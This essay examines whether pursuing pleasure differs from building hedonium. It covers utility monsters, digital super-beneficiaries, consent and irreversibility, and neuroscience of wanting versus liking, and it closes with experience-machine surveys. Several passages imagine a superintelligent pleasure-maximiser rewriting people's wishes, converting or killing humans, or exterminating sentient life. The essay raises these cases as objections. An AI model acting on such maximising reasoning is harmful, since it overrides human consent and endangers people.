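Häggström is right that, for a utilitarian who has no doubts, a pleasure in the Milky Way is worth the same whatever is going on in Andromeda, and calling the loss a tiny fraction doesn't make it any smaller. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* similarly warns that a future with a minute fraction of the best possible value may sound barren even though it would be wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a galaxy's worth of flourishing could be billions of times as valuable as a future confined to our solar system.

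Fractions do matter to someone dividing the universe between moral views she isn't sure about. If her confidence is split evenly between hedonistic utilitarianism and a view on which human civilisation matters, the preserve achieves nearly everything that matters on each view. It is an excellent compromise, but someone certain of hedonistic utilitarianism would never propose it.

### The utility monster

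Nozick's utility monster raises the same problem within a single town. Suppose the diner gets one unit of pleasure from a tart and the monster gets a hundred. A utilitarian waiter should give the monster her tart, and then everyone else's. If the monster's pleasure in eating the customers would outweigh what they lose, the waiter should let it eat them too. Nozick thought this result counted against utilitarianism.

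Derek Parfit replied that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, so our reactions to the utility monster may be unreliable. But he added that a large enough population has the same effect, and that we can easily imagine one. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Shulman and Bostrom, describes several ways software could come to resemble the monster. Digital minds might copy themselves in moments, think thousands or even millions of times as fast as we do, and enjoy the same pleasure repeatedly without getting bored. The paper calls such minds "super-beneficiaries" because "monster" is pejorative.

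These minds would also be a problem for non-utilitarians. Suppose the energy needed to support one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life if it went to the minds. If a government paid every citizen the same basic income and its digital citizens kept copying themselves, it would soon run out of money or have to cut the payment below what a human can live on. Giving priority to whoever is worst off would deal with a happy utility monster, because the monster would lose its claim once it was doing better than someone else. But the rule would fail against a miserable monster that gained almost nothing from the resources it received and so remained the worst off forever.

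According to Shulman and Bostrom, simple utilitarianism implies that we should hand everything over to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful to them. They prefer a split in which the super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. The super-beneficiaries would lose almost nothing, and people would still be vastly richer than they are now. The human share of a hundred billion galaxies would be ten million, which is much more generous than the Milky Way preserve.

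A utility monster needn't have an unusual goal. It may want a tart for the same reason an ordinary diner does, and it would be harmless in a restaurant that served one slice per customer. It becomes dangerous because the waiter follows a rule of giving everything to whoever enjoys it most.

### Consent and displacement

People who object to the builder but not to the drinker can point first to consent. The drinker chose his drink. If he secretly put heroin in another customer's glass, he would be committing a serious crime, however good she felt afterwards. The builder would convert billions of people without their consent, and many of them would have refused.

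Hedonists usually have practical reasons for respecting people's choices, since most of us hate having others run our lives and often know best what will make us happy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*, Rawlette thinks a hedonist shouldn't override a person's autonomy except in situations so unlike the usual thought experiments that doing so would no longer seem strange. Unfortunately, the chance to create a galaxy's worth of pleasure might be one of those situations.

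A clever machine might also get our agreement. If it gave people true information and good arguments and they all chose conversion, it would be hard to object on grounds of consent. But it could skip the persuasion and rewrite everyone's wishes so that they welcomed conversion. Most of us would give that agreement as little weight as a signature obtained by drugging someone. A hedonistic utilitarian can object to the rewriting only if it leads to less pleasure or more pain.

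Displacement is less distinctive of the builder, because private indulgence can also take things from other people. As an example of a human as single-minded as a paperclip-maximising machine, Häggström suggests a drug addict who robs his poor old mother of her welfare money to buy heroin. We blame the son more for the robbery than for wanting to feel good. The builder also takes what belongs to others, and kills them.

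A utilitarian will say that the two cases differ because the son's mother loses more than he gains, while the builder creates far more pleasure than it destroys. Critics reply that settlers on a thinly populated continent could have used the same argument to justify killing a few thousand hunter-gatherers to make room for millions of comfortable descendants. Utilitarians point out that, in practice, massacres cause appalling suffering and seldom bring the expected benefits. That is a good answer about settlers, but it doesn't apply to a machine that kills painlessly and produces exactly the pleasure predicted. Anyone who still objects to the machine must think that killing people is bad for some reason besides the suffering involved. A hedonist can count the pleasure the victims would have had, but the builder has already subtracted that from its total.

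One objection to the exchange is that merely possible beings have no claim on us. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." If that is true, the builder can't justify killing anyone by the happiness of minds that don't exist yet. But as Shulman and Bostrom note, a strict version of this view would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and most people reject it because of results like that. A weaker version gives existing people extra weight but not absolute priority. Even if each of us counted a million times as much as a possible mind, the builder could still outweigh our interests by making enough minds.

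### Irreversibility and the cost of error

Someone who drinks too much at dinner can drink less next week, and even a heroin user sometimes quits. A shockwave would be much harder to stop. If people changed their minds after sending out probes at nearly the speed of light, a message to stop could not reach the probes until they had converted a great deal of matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we will capture essentially all the resources we will ever have during the early periods of space settlement.

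MacAskill has proposed that humanity first spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, working out what is worth doing. He compares this to spending five minutes on the choice of a restaurant for a two-hour dinner. Utilitarians might worry about the pleasure lost in the meantime, but the distances in *A Map of the Universe* suggest that the cost would be small. Light from here can eventually reach places about 15 billion light years away. A delay of ten thousand years brings that limit closer by roughly ten thousand light years, so the lost share of the reachable volume is about:

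3 × 10,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000 = 0.000002

Two millionths of six billion galaxies is still about twelve thousand galaxies, a loss Häggström would not consider trivial. But if ten thousand years of thought raised the chance of using the universe well by even one in a thousand, the gain would be hundreds of times greater than the loss. So a utilitarian has reason to wait, as long as civilisation is likely to survive the delay.

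Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines" that live in bliss without autonomy or growth. If knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, that future loses almost everything of value. But if only feelings matter, as hedonists claim, a future of artists and scientists loses just as much, because its resources could have supported happiness machines instead. Uncertainty about hedonism therefore gives us no more reason to fear a future of happiness machines than one of artists and scientists.

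The symmetry no longer holds if we aren't sure that hedonium would feel anything. We know people like us can enjoy themselves, so a galaxy of artists would almost certainly contain some pleasure, whereas a galaxy of hedonium might contain none, which would make it worthless on every view.

Häggström also suggests that evolution may have led us to overestimate how happy we are. If a superintelligence discovered that every possible life contains more suffering than pleasure, the best attainable balance would be zero, and it would set out to exterminate everything that feels. Most people say they are happy on the whole, but he sees no reason to trust these reports.

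Large numbers also make moral uncertainty hard to handle. Suppose that a galaxy of good human lives is worth 1 whether or not hedonism is true, and that a galaxy of hedonium is worth 1,000 if hedonism is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who gives hedonism only a 1% chance of being true would work out the expected values as follows:

| Use of the galaxy | If hedonism is true (1%) | If it is false (99%) | Expected value |
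|---|---|---|---|
| Good human lives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedonium | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |

She should apparently choose hedonium, although she is 99% sure that it is worthless. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar result, in which some methods for dealing with moral uncertainty imply that a person should devote all resources to super-beneficiaries even if she thinks this is probably not the best use of them. They find it more plausible that she should set some resources aside for existing people. The table also assumes that we can measure the two theories' values in the same units, which many philosophers doubt.

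The diner risks much less, because if she is wrong about the value of pleasure, she has wasted only an evening and the price of a tart.

### Whether the objection is only to imposing the goal

A defender of hedonium can say that these are objections to imposing the goal on other people, and that the goal itself may be fine. A doctor who wants everyone in her town to be healthy has a good aim, even if a colleague would pursue it by vaccinating people at gunpoint.

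A powerful machine that maximised something nobler than pleasure would be no safer for us. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could have more and deeper friendships than we can, and could pursue elaborate projects without losing interest. So a machine built to maximise friendship and achievement could also produce more of both by putting the matter in our bodies to other use, and might replace us with digital minds. It would violate our consent and take our planet, just as a pleasure-maximiser would. Those wrongs come from maximising with enormous power, and would remain if almost any other goal replaced pleasure.

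But this defence is available to someone who wants hedonium only if she accepts limits on what she may do to maximise the pleasure in the universe. A hedonistic utilitarian in Rosenqvist's sense accepts no such limits, because she thinks an act is right only because of the pleasure and pain it produces. She has to say that imposing the goal is right whenever doing so produces the most pleasure.

### An optimiser confined to lifeless galaxies

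We can separate the goal from its imposition on others by supposing that the optimiser works only in lifeless galaxies and can be relied on to stay there. Pearce discusses a similar compromise, which he considers theoretically inelegant but effective in practice. The utilitronium shockwave would start outside the region where people live, leaving them on an island of intelligent, varied happiness. He expects that most people who dislike utilitronium wouldn't mind. Pearce says that someone asked today whether an anonymous rock on the far side of the Moon could be turned into utilitronium would probably be indifferent.

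Nobody lives in these galaxies, so making hedonium there would displace no one and require no one's consent. Someone who still objects needs a different reason, and she might say that hedonium is worthless. But if the harmless pill that the diner takes on a free evening does him some good just by making him feel wonderful, hedonium that feels wonderful seems at least a little better than bare rock. Unless the objector holds, as some people do, that pleasure is good only as part of a life, she should probably admit that the first lump of hedonium is an improvement.

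The objector can still deny that a second galaxy of bliss is as good as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if diversity matters morally, a future of identical lives could lose almost all its value, however well each life is designed. Similarly, a town gains far less from its millionth copy of *Middlemarch* than from its first. The hedonist will answer that books don't feel anything, whereas each copy of a blissful mind feels its own bliss, and the existence of other copies doesn't weaken it. We wouldn't think a torture mattered less because it was identical to a million others. The objector could reply that suffering matters each time it occurs but that the value of good things depends partly on their variety. She would then have to explain the difference, though Pearce and many others already think that pleasure and pain matter in different ways.

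The other remaining question is what else we could do with the galaxies. People are indifferent to what happens to the rock on the Moon partly because they have no plans for it. When the recent defender of the shockwave proposed to spare every solar system that contains life, someone replied that they would like a lot of the remaining matter for art, culture and diverse conscious beings. They didn't mind if hedonists converted their own share of the universe, but they wouldn't hand over 99.9999% of it. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of the cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", and that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them. If so, even lifeless galaxies might not be free for us to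 use, though this is very speculative.

One member of KatjaGrace's reading group liked the idea of dividing the galaxies among moral theories because it avoids staking everything on one of them, but noticed that some theories conflict even across galaxies. If one group creates worlds of noble struggle, a negative utilitarian will object to the suffering in them however far away they are. Hedonium would be less contentious because it contains no suffering, so people who find it pointless could object only to the wasted resources.

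We can remove even that complaint by imagining a galaxy that nobody else will ever be able to use, and that the optimiser can only turn into hedonium or leave as rock and gas. Many people would probably be indifferent again. That would count against the idea that the goal is wicked, since we aren't indifferent to wickedness. But it wouldn't support hedonistic utilitarianism either, which implies that converting the galaxy would be better than everything good that has ever happened on Earth.

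## Whether pleasure-seekers want pleasure itself

The no-difference argument assumes that diners and drug users want pleasure for the way it feels. If a diner instead wants the tart, and pleasure is only what she feels when she gets it, then her goal has a different object from the hedonium-builder's. Philosophers have mostly used introspection to examine whether people want pleasure itself. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have also run experiments on animals and a few on people, and some of their results fit the assumption poorly.

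### Butler's stone

Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, distinguishes self-love, a general desire for our own happiness, from particular passions such as hunger, ambition and love of a friend, which aim at things outside us. He argues that pleasure depends on the passions. He thinks we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we already have an appetite for food and none for stones. On this view, someone who wanted nothing except her own happiness could never be happy, because nothing she could get would please her.

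A critic might say that the passions are forms of self-love too, since a man who takes revenge satisfies his own desire. Butler replies that we would then have to call every possible action self-interested, even when a man knowingly ruins himself to harm an enemy. We would still need another word for the cool calculation of one's own advantage.

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, thought Butler had overstated his case. He could detect no earlier desire behind many of his own pleasures of sight, hearing and smell. For example, someone walking past a garden may enjoy the smell of jasmine without having wanted to smell anything.

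The stone also doesn't show what people ultimately want. The diner may have an appetite for tarts only because earlier tarts tasted good, and a psychological hedonist can say the same about every other desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soldier chooses a painful death to save her comrades, and the hedonist can suppose that she expected half a second of a hero's pleasure. This explanation is hard to refute because it would fit whatever the soldier did, which is a weakness in a theory about what moves people. It would also be hard to design an experiment that separates what people want for its own sake from what they want for the sake of something else.

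Sidgwick suggests something closer to a test. He found hunger to be a direct impulse to eat. A gourmand also desires the pleasure of eating, which shows when he takes steps to make himself hungrier and holds back at the table to prolong and vary the meal. Hunger alone wouldn't lead him to do either. By this test, a diner who saves room for dessert and eats it in small forkfuls wants the pleasure as well as the food. The two desires can also conflict, as in Sidgwick's example of a man of weak self-control who has fasted too long and eats more than he knows is good for him.

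Sidgwick concluded that people desire pleasure but normally desire other things too. That seems the most reasonable reading of ordinary experience, but it relies heavily on his introspection.

### The paradox of hedonism

Sidgwick observed that someone who wants pleasure too single-mindedly gets less of it, which he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism. Before a game, a player usually doesn't care about winning. He wants the excitement of the contest, but to get it in full he has to start wanting to win. If he keeps thinking about how much fun he is having, he won't play with much spirit. Similarly, a scholar enjoys study most when curiosity makes her forget herself.

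He thought it applied to some pleasures more than others, and that it was scarcely visible in what he called passive sensual pleasures. A glutton who thinks all morning about the pleasure of eating still gets hungry and enjoys his lunch. This matters for the no-difference argument because its usual examples are sweets, drugs and electrodes, and a person can aim directly at those pleasures without spoiling them.

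Sidgwick thought that even the pursuit of active pleasures, though self-limiting in practice, needn't fail. A sensible hedonist stops thinking about her aim while she is absorbed in something else, and returns to that aim when she next has to choose what to do. People manage this easily in their pastimes. They also often forget why they started something, like the man who began earning money to enjoy life and now only earns money. Sidgwick even thought that someone who began interested only in his own pleasure could acquire other interests by working at them.

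Sidgwick admitted one exception. Some people describe a special joy in complete self-sacrifice, which a hedonist can't have because no one can sincerely be willing to lose his happiness while also arranging to secure it. But this joy is so rare that Sidgwick didn't think a hedonist should worry much about missing it.

### Whether the paradox binds an engineer

The paradox depends on attention. The player who keeps checking whether he is enjoying himself has less attention left for the game, so his aim reduces his own pleasure but nobody else's. An engineer who produces pleasure in others has the aim, while they have the pleasure. A mother who hides chocolate eggs in the garden wants her children to have fun, while the children want the eggs. They enjoy the hunt no less because she planned it for their enjoyment. The hedonium-builder can likewise think about pleasure constantly without reducing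 the pleasure it produces.

The paradox constrains what the builder can make. If the builder wanted minds that enjoyed research or art, it would have to give them curiosity or an ideal of beauty, and let them forget about pleasure while they worked. A builder that specialised in these pleasures would fill its galaxy with beings who did not share its goal. But it could avoid the problem by sticking to passive pleasures, because a mind with nothing but reward circuitry can't think about its enjoyment and so can't spoil it that way.

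If Butler is right, even the simplest hedonium needs a desire for something other than pleasure. The builder could meet this requirement by giving each mind an appetite for a certain signal and then sending the signal. If Sidgwick is right that some pleasures come without any earlier desire, hedonium would not need such a desire.

An engineer who works on her own brain is in a different position, because she both has the aim and feels the pleasure. She might give herself a passion for chess, which would be quicker than Sidgwick's method of practising until she cared about it. But while she played, she would want to win and would no longer be aiming only at pleasure.

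### Olds and Milner's rats

A rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain looks like the clearest case of an animal that goes straight for pleasure. James Olds and Peter Milner had originally planned to explore a brain region that controls sleep, according to Olds's account, reposted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. But Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the part of an open field where it had last received a current, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Nobody definitively verified the location of this rat's electrode, but an X-ray suggested that the tip lay in or near the septal area, a part of the forebrain, as *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* notes.

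Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*). Four rats with septal electrodes spent between 75% and 92% of the time responding while the lever worked. With the current off, this fell to between 6% and 21%, according to SimpleStudy's school revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. The effect was large, but the sample was small.

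In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reports that rats given no current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. A rewarding current raised the rate to 200 or more an hour, and at the best sites rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. Olds also tried to sample the middle and front of the brain at random with 76 electrodes. Rats sought the current at 36 of these points, avoided it at 11, and were indifferent to it at the other 29.

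Olds wondered whether the pressing was just a compulsion that a small box produced, so he had hungry rats run a maze, some for food and some for the current. On their first run of the first day, the rats running for current took over 100 seconds on average. By the first run of the fourth day they took 12 seconds, although they had not yet received any current that day. They had evidently learned where it was and were heading for it. In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross a grid that shocked its feet to reach the next lever. Well-fed rats accepted far more painful shocks for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food accepted for a meal.

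When Olds ran his experiments, the leading theory was that animals act only to reduce discomfort, such as hunger or pain. Olds's rats had no obvious discomfort to relieve, yet they worked to get more stimulation. This supports the hedonist's idea that attractive things, as well as pain, can motivate an animal.

The rat whose 48-hour record Olds published pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, fell asleep, and went back to pressing when it woke. In popular versions of the story, the rat presses until it dies. *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay that favours redesigning the brain for lifelong happiness, describes this stereotype as an "enraptured frenzy of lever-pressing" that ends in death from self-neglect. Animals in other experiments may have fared worse than Olds's rat, and Olds wrote that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, kept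 going for as long as they physically could.

He found a different pattern in the septal area, further forward in the brain. One rat with an electrode there pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day. When it had access all day, it pressed only 1,000 times in 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. So at least one rat seemed able to get enough stimulation in the area that the 1954 paper's title mentions.

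Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain". Olds later wrote that many people considered the stimulated regions counterparts of the good things of life. But he measured only what rats would do for the current. A rat that crosses a painful grid must, at least in some sense, want what is on the other side, but it might not enjoy it.

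### What Heath's patients felt

People can describe what electrical brain stimulation feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in patients' brains from the 1950s onwards. In 1963 he described two men who could stimulate several parts of their own brains by pressing buttons. One, who had narcolepsy, preferred the button for his septal area. He said it made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached one, and he explained that he was trying to when he pressed the button, sometimes frantically.

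The other man had epilepsy. Septal stimulation gave him pleasant feelings too, but he most often pressed a button that stimulated part of his thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain. This irritated him, but he felt he was about to recall a memory and kept pressing to bring it into focus. Anyone who judged his pleasure by counting presses, as people often do with rats, would have been wrong about which button he found most pleasant.

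Heath reported stronger pleasure in 1972. A young man with epilepsy and depression pressed the stimulation button up to 1,500 times in three hours, appeared overwhelmed with euphoria, and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath was using the stimulation to try to change the man's sexual orientation, so he had a professional interest in describing it as pleasant, and the patient may have felt pressure to agree.

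These reports suggest that an electrode can produce real pleasure, and also that people will keep pressing a button for other reasons. We can't tell from them how often either happens. Heath had few patients, all seriously ill, and no comparison group, so his results are too weak to support the claim in *Wireheading Done Right* that people stimulate themselves compulsively mainly when they are suffering.

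### Wanting and liking

Olds's experiments did not separate the drive to get something from the pleasure of having it. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career distinguishing the two. He calls the drive "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", and argues that partly separate brain systems produce them. In the LessWrong post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Lukeprog (2011) used this research to argue that people desire more than pleasure.

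Researchers can measure liking without relying on effort by watching animals' faces. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at an unpleasant one, and they lick more at sweet things when they are hungry. They normally gape at very strong salt, but lick their lips at it when their bodies are short of salt. People short of salt also report that strong salt becomes pleasant, so the rats' expressions seem to reflect something like human enjoyment.

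In 1989 Berridge and his colleagues studied rats after a toxin had destroyed most of the neurons that supply the brain with dopamine. Such rats will starve beside a full dish unless someone feeds them. Yet when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats still licked their lips normally. If dopamine were the brain's pleasure chemical, as many scientists had thought, the rats should no longer have enjoyed the sugar.

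Raising dopamine increases wanting. Lukeprog describes mice with unusually high dopamine levels, which worked harder than ordinary mice for sweet food and were less easily distracted on the way to it. Once they had the food, they showed no more signs of liking it.

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons. Lukeprog cites Sienkiewicz-Jarosz and colleagues for the claim that chocolate milk tastes as good to patients as to healthy people. Their 2005 study compared 30 patients with 33 healthy people, but most of the samples were paper discs soaked in sweet, bitter, sour or salty solutions. The patients generally found them as pleasant as the healthy people did. This fits Berridge's theory, but it is a weaker test than the one on rats, because patients lose only part of their dopamine and usually take medicine that replaces some of it.

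Some Parkinson's patients start taking this medicine compulsively. Evans and colleagues, whom lukeprog also cites, found in 2006 that the amount of dopamine the drug released in these patients correlated with how much they said they wanted it, but not with how much they said they liked it. Other researchers have used drugs or a special diet to lower dopamine in people taking amphetamine or cocaine. The participants wanted the stimulant less but still got pleasure from it.

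Yvain writes in *Are wireheads happy?*, citing the website Wireheading.com, that scientists at Michigan could knock out either wanting or liking in rats without affecting the other. The experiments described above support only half of this claim. They show that liking can survive a loss of wanting, but not that rats without any liking would go on eating exactly as much as before.

Researchers have seen the same facial expressions in rats whose forebrains they had disconnected and in babies born without most of the upper brain, so a face can react to sugar even when there may be no one who feels pleasure. The expressions probably do accompany pleasure in healthy animals, but counting a rat's licks isn't enough to show that it feels anything.

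### Whether wanting is a goal

A psychological hedonist could answer that wanting depends on past pleasure. Perhaps the mice work hard for sweets only because sweets have pleased them before. Tindell and colleagues tested something close to this in 2009. They taught rats that a particular signal meant a squirt of salt solution so strong that the rats had always disliked it. Then they made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives and gave the signal again. Cells in a part of the brain that responds to reward fired strongly at once, although the rats had never yet enjoyed strong salt. (Lukeprog's summary has the rats tasting the salt at this point. In fact, the crucial trials used the signal alone, which is what rules out the explanation that they had just discovered how good it was.)

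This is good evidence that an animal can be drawn to something that has never given it pleasure, but it doesn't show that people have final goals besides pleasure. Wanting in Berridge's sense is a pull, often set off by the sight or smell of a reward, and a person can feel it while hoping to resist. The diner's wish for her friend to recover from a divorce is a considered one and may involve no such pull. The behavioural scientist David Williams draws a similar distinction in a theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, with one brain pathway for hedonic motivation and another for reflective motivation.

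One commenter on lukeprog's post objected that the neuroscience did not support the post's broader message about travel, companionship and success. If wanting is just another brain process, a better machine could stimulate it along with liking. The commenter was right that the rat experiments can't show whether friendship matters to people for its own sake. For that, we have to rely on the kind of evidence Butler and Sidgwick used, or on people's choices, including their answers about imagined machines.

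### Addicts and the hedonium-builder

Yvain gives an example of wanting something more without liking it more. Pringles were nowhere near Yvain's favourite food, and on most days Yvain didn't want any. But after eating one, Yvain wanted a second much more, although the crisps tasted no better than before. People can also enjoy an activity but feel little desire to start it. Yvain loved every moment of writing a novel but never got past the second chapter, because it was so hard to sit down and start.

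Much addiction seems to resemble the crisps example. Smokers may enjoy a cigarette and want to avoid withdrawal, but Yvain doubts that these motives fully explain why quitting is so hard. On Berridge's theory, repeated drug use can make the wanting system more sensitive while the pleasure stays the same or fades. An addict in this state is a poor model of a pleasure-maximiser. The builder would switch immediately if offered a cheaper and more intense source of pleasure, but the addict might agree that a week by the sea would be far more enjoyable and still spend the money on heroin.

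This weakens one step in the no-difference argument, because an addict who wants a drug without much liking it isn't pursuing the same thing as the builder. It also weakens a common objection to hedonium. Hedonium is supposed to be all enjoyment, with no need for craving, while people who picture it as a galaxy of addicts are imagining desperate craving with little enjoyment.

A careless builder could still make a machine that maximises desire instead of pleasure. Yvain quotes a summary saying that pleasure is relatively hard for a brain to generate because several opioid sites have to act together, while several pathways can each produce desire. A machine that measured its success by how hard minds worked for another dose might fill a galaxy with minds like Heath's second patient, always feeling that they were about to remember something.

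Many drug users don't fit this description. A person who takes heroin for the first time has no habit to maintain, and heroin acts on the opioid system, which researchers link more closely to liking. If he takes it because he has heard how wonderful it feels, he probably wants pleasure itself. The same is probably true of someone who occasionally drinks a glass of wine for the pleasant feeling.

### Satiation and tolerance

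Satiation, which ends the diner's interest after one slice, and tolerance both limit human pleasure-seeking. Butler held a related view, that we can enjoy only so much, and that desire for enjoyment beyond that limit is useless and often painful.

*Wirehead Hedonism* claims that these limits come from the things we enjoy, not from pleasure itself. We tire of food, drink and sex, but supposedly never of direct brain stimulation in the right place, where boredom is "neurochemically impossible". The rats with hypothalamic electrodes give this some support. So do the mice in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, which pressed a lever to activate their dopamine neurons with laser light and showed no sign of satiety. But since dopamine drives wanting, these results may show only that wanting can go on indefinitely. Olds's septal rat slowed down, and we don't know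 whether it had stopped enjoying the current or only stopped seeking it.

Tolerance varies too. Morphine makes rats work more readily for electrical brain stimulation, and *Heroin and its metabolites* describes a study in which this effect did not fade over several weeks of rising, intermittent doses. This seems to conflict with the common belief that the effects of opioids always weaken with repeated use. But this study, too, measured how readily rats work for stimulation, and regular users may still find that the high itself weakens.

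An engineer would try to remove both limits. *Wirehead Hedonism* describes feedback mechanisms that stop well-being from lasting, including a chemical called GABA that inhibits dopamine neurons, and proposes resetting them genetically. Nobody knows how to do this safely. If it worked, the result would be unlike any human life so far, but the wish behind it is not so strange. Sidgwick's gourmand already treats fullness as an obstacle and tries to delay it. He would take a pill that let him enjoy another six courses, while people who are glad to be full would decline it.

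### Pleasures people seek for the feeling

The no-difference argument is strongest for simple sensory enjoyment. The diner's interest in her tart depends on how it tastes, whereas an addict may keep seeking a drug after it has stopped pleasing him. If she has a cold and can't taste the tart, she will probably leave most of it. She might also be happy with an artificial sweetener that tasted exactly like sugar, which suggests that she doesn't care about the sugar itself. People also end warm baths and massages when they stop feeling good.

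A follower of Butler could say that the diner has an appetite for sweetness and gets pleasure from satisfying it. She might then refuse a pill that gave her the same pleasure with no taste. If she would refuse it, she wants the pleasure of tasting something sweet, which is a narrower goal than the builder's.

The pleasure of smelling jasmine is harder for Butler's follower to explain. The passer-by had no earlier desire or craving for the smell to satisfy. Once she notices it, she slows down to go on enjoying it, and the most natural explanation is that she wants the pleasure to last. Sidgwick thought that pleasure by its nature makes us want to sustain it. If so, she and the builder want the same thing, though she wants it only for herself and for about as long as it takes to pass the garden.

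## What people choose when offered engineered pleasure

Another way to find out whether people want pleasure itself is to offer them as much as they like and see whether they accept. Nobody can make the offer for real, so philosophers describe it and ask people what they would do. The answers vary a great deal with the description. If a small change in the offer changes many people's minds, they probably care about whatever changed.

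### Nozick's three reasons for refusing

In the 1974 version of Nozick's experience machine, users choose their experiences for two years at a time, then spend ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank choosing the next two years. Others can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them.

Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine. First, he thought people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. He called plugging in a kind of suicide. Third, he argued that the machine confines its users to a world made by humans, when many of them want contact with something deeper.

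Nozick then imagined machines that would meet some of these complaints. A transformation machine would turn its users into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and a result machine would bring about whatever they would have achieved in the world. He still found them disturbing, mainly because they would live our lives for us.

These objections don't apply to eating a chocolate tart, because the diner really is eating it and is the same person afterwards. In a second version of the thought experiment, from 1989, Nozick allowed that the machine's pleasures might be quite acceptable in limited doses, but he objected to spending the rest of one's life there. He noted that some people regard psychoactive drugs as small experience machines, while others regard them as a way to reach a deeper reality, so his third reason could count for or against them.

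Hedonium does much worse by these standards. It does nothing, has no character to speak of, and may not perceive any world at all.

### Status quo bias

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 66 of them (about 84%) preferred reality.

Many people who refused to enter Nozick's experience machine had reasons he hadn't given. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of them seemed to reject something the scenario told them to assume, such as that the machine works. Another 9% said it would be depressing to come out every two years, which is a reason a hedonist could give. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people. Weijers also attributed 10% of the refusals to overactive imagination, including those of students who found the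 machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia fairly objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own objections to it.

Some people may refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives the example of students who received a mug or a chocolate bar, at random, for filling out a survey. Only about 10% swapped when given the chance. If they had chosen by taste, we would expect about half to swap.

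To remove the advantage of familiarity, Weijers imagines a philosopher who goes to a conference and learns that she has lived her life so far in an experience machine. She visits reality and finds it slightly dull. Nearly all of her friends and family are in machines or don't exist, and the man she knows as Dad is not her real father. In Weijers's experience, far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's.

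In similar surveys published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. According to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), each version went to 24 students. When told that their real life was in a maximum security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. Half chose to stay when told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 59% when told only that their real life was nothing like the life they knew.

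In the prison version of De Brigard's reversed question, only 13% of people chose reality. Accounts of these surveys sometimes report that figure without mentioning the prison, but even someone who cared a great deal about reality might have stayed in the machine to avoid prison. The Monaco version is better evidence of bias, because if people just preferred reality to illusion, nearly all of them should have left for a life that was both real and luxurious.

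The students who chose to stay in the machine may have had a better reason than habit. Basil Smith, a critic of De Brigard's surveys, pointed out that leaving also means losing everyone you know. A student who stays may care more about keeping her mother than about living in Monaco, even if her mother is only part of the program.

Weijers later tested how much relationships matter. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, about a single-user machine that provides enhanced versions of the user's favourite people. He told them to ignore the effects on their families, and 42% thought it would be best for them to accept. He told another 101 people that all their friends and relatives had already entered separate machines and would never contact them again. In that group, 68% would accept.

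Reality was the same in both versions, except that in one the people they loved had left it. So some of those who turn down Nozick's machine probably do so for the sake of their friends, and would have little interest in reality without them. Nozick suspected something like this in 1989, when he imagined a machine that gives everyone the same illusion. He found a shared illusion less objectionable than a private one, but still objectionable.

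In the same research, people who had felt depressed that week, or who were interested in virtual reality, were more likely to accept the machine. Weijers warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for how many he tested, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

### Boris and the equal lives

In his 2014 paper, Weijers tried to minimise the status quo bias. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked students to ignore Boris's family and say what would be best for Boris himself.

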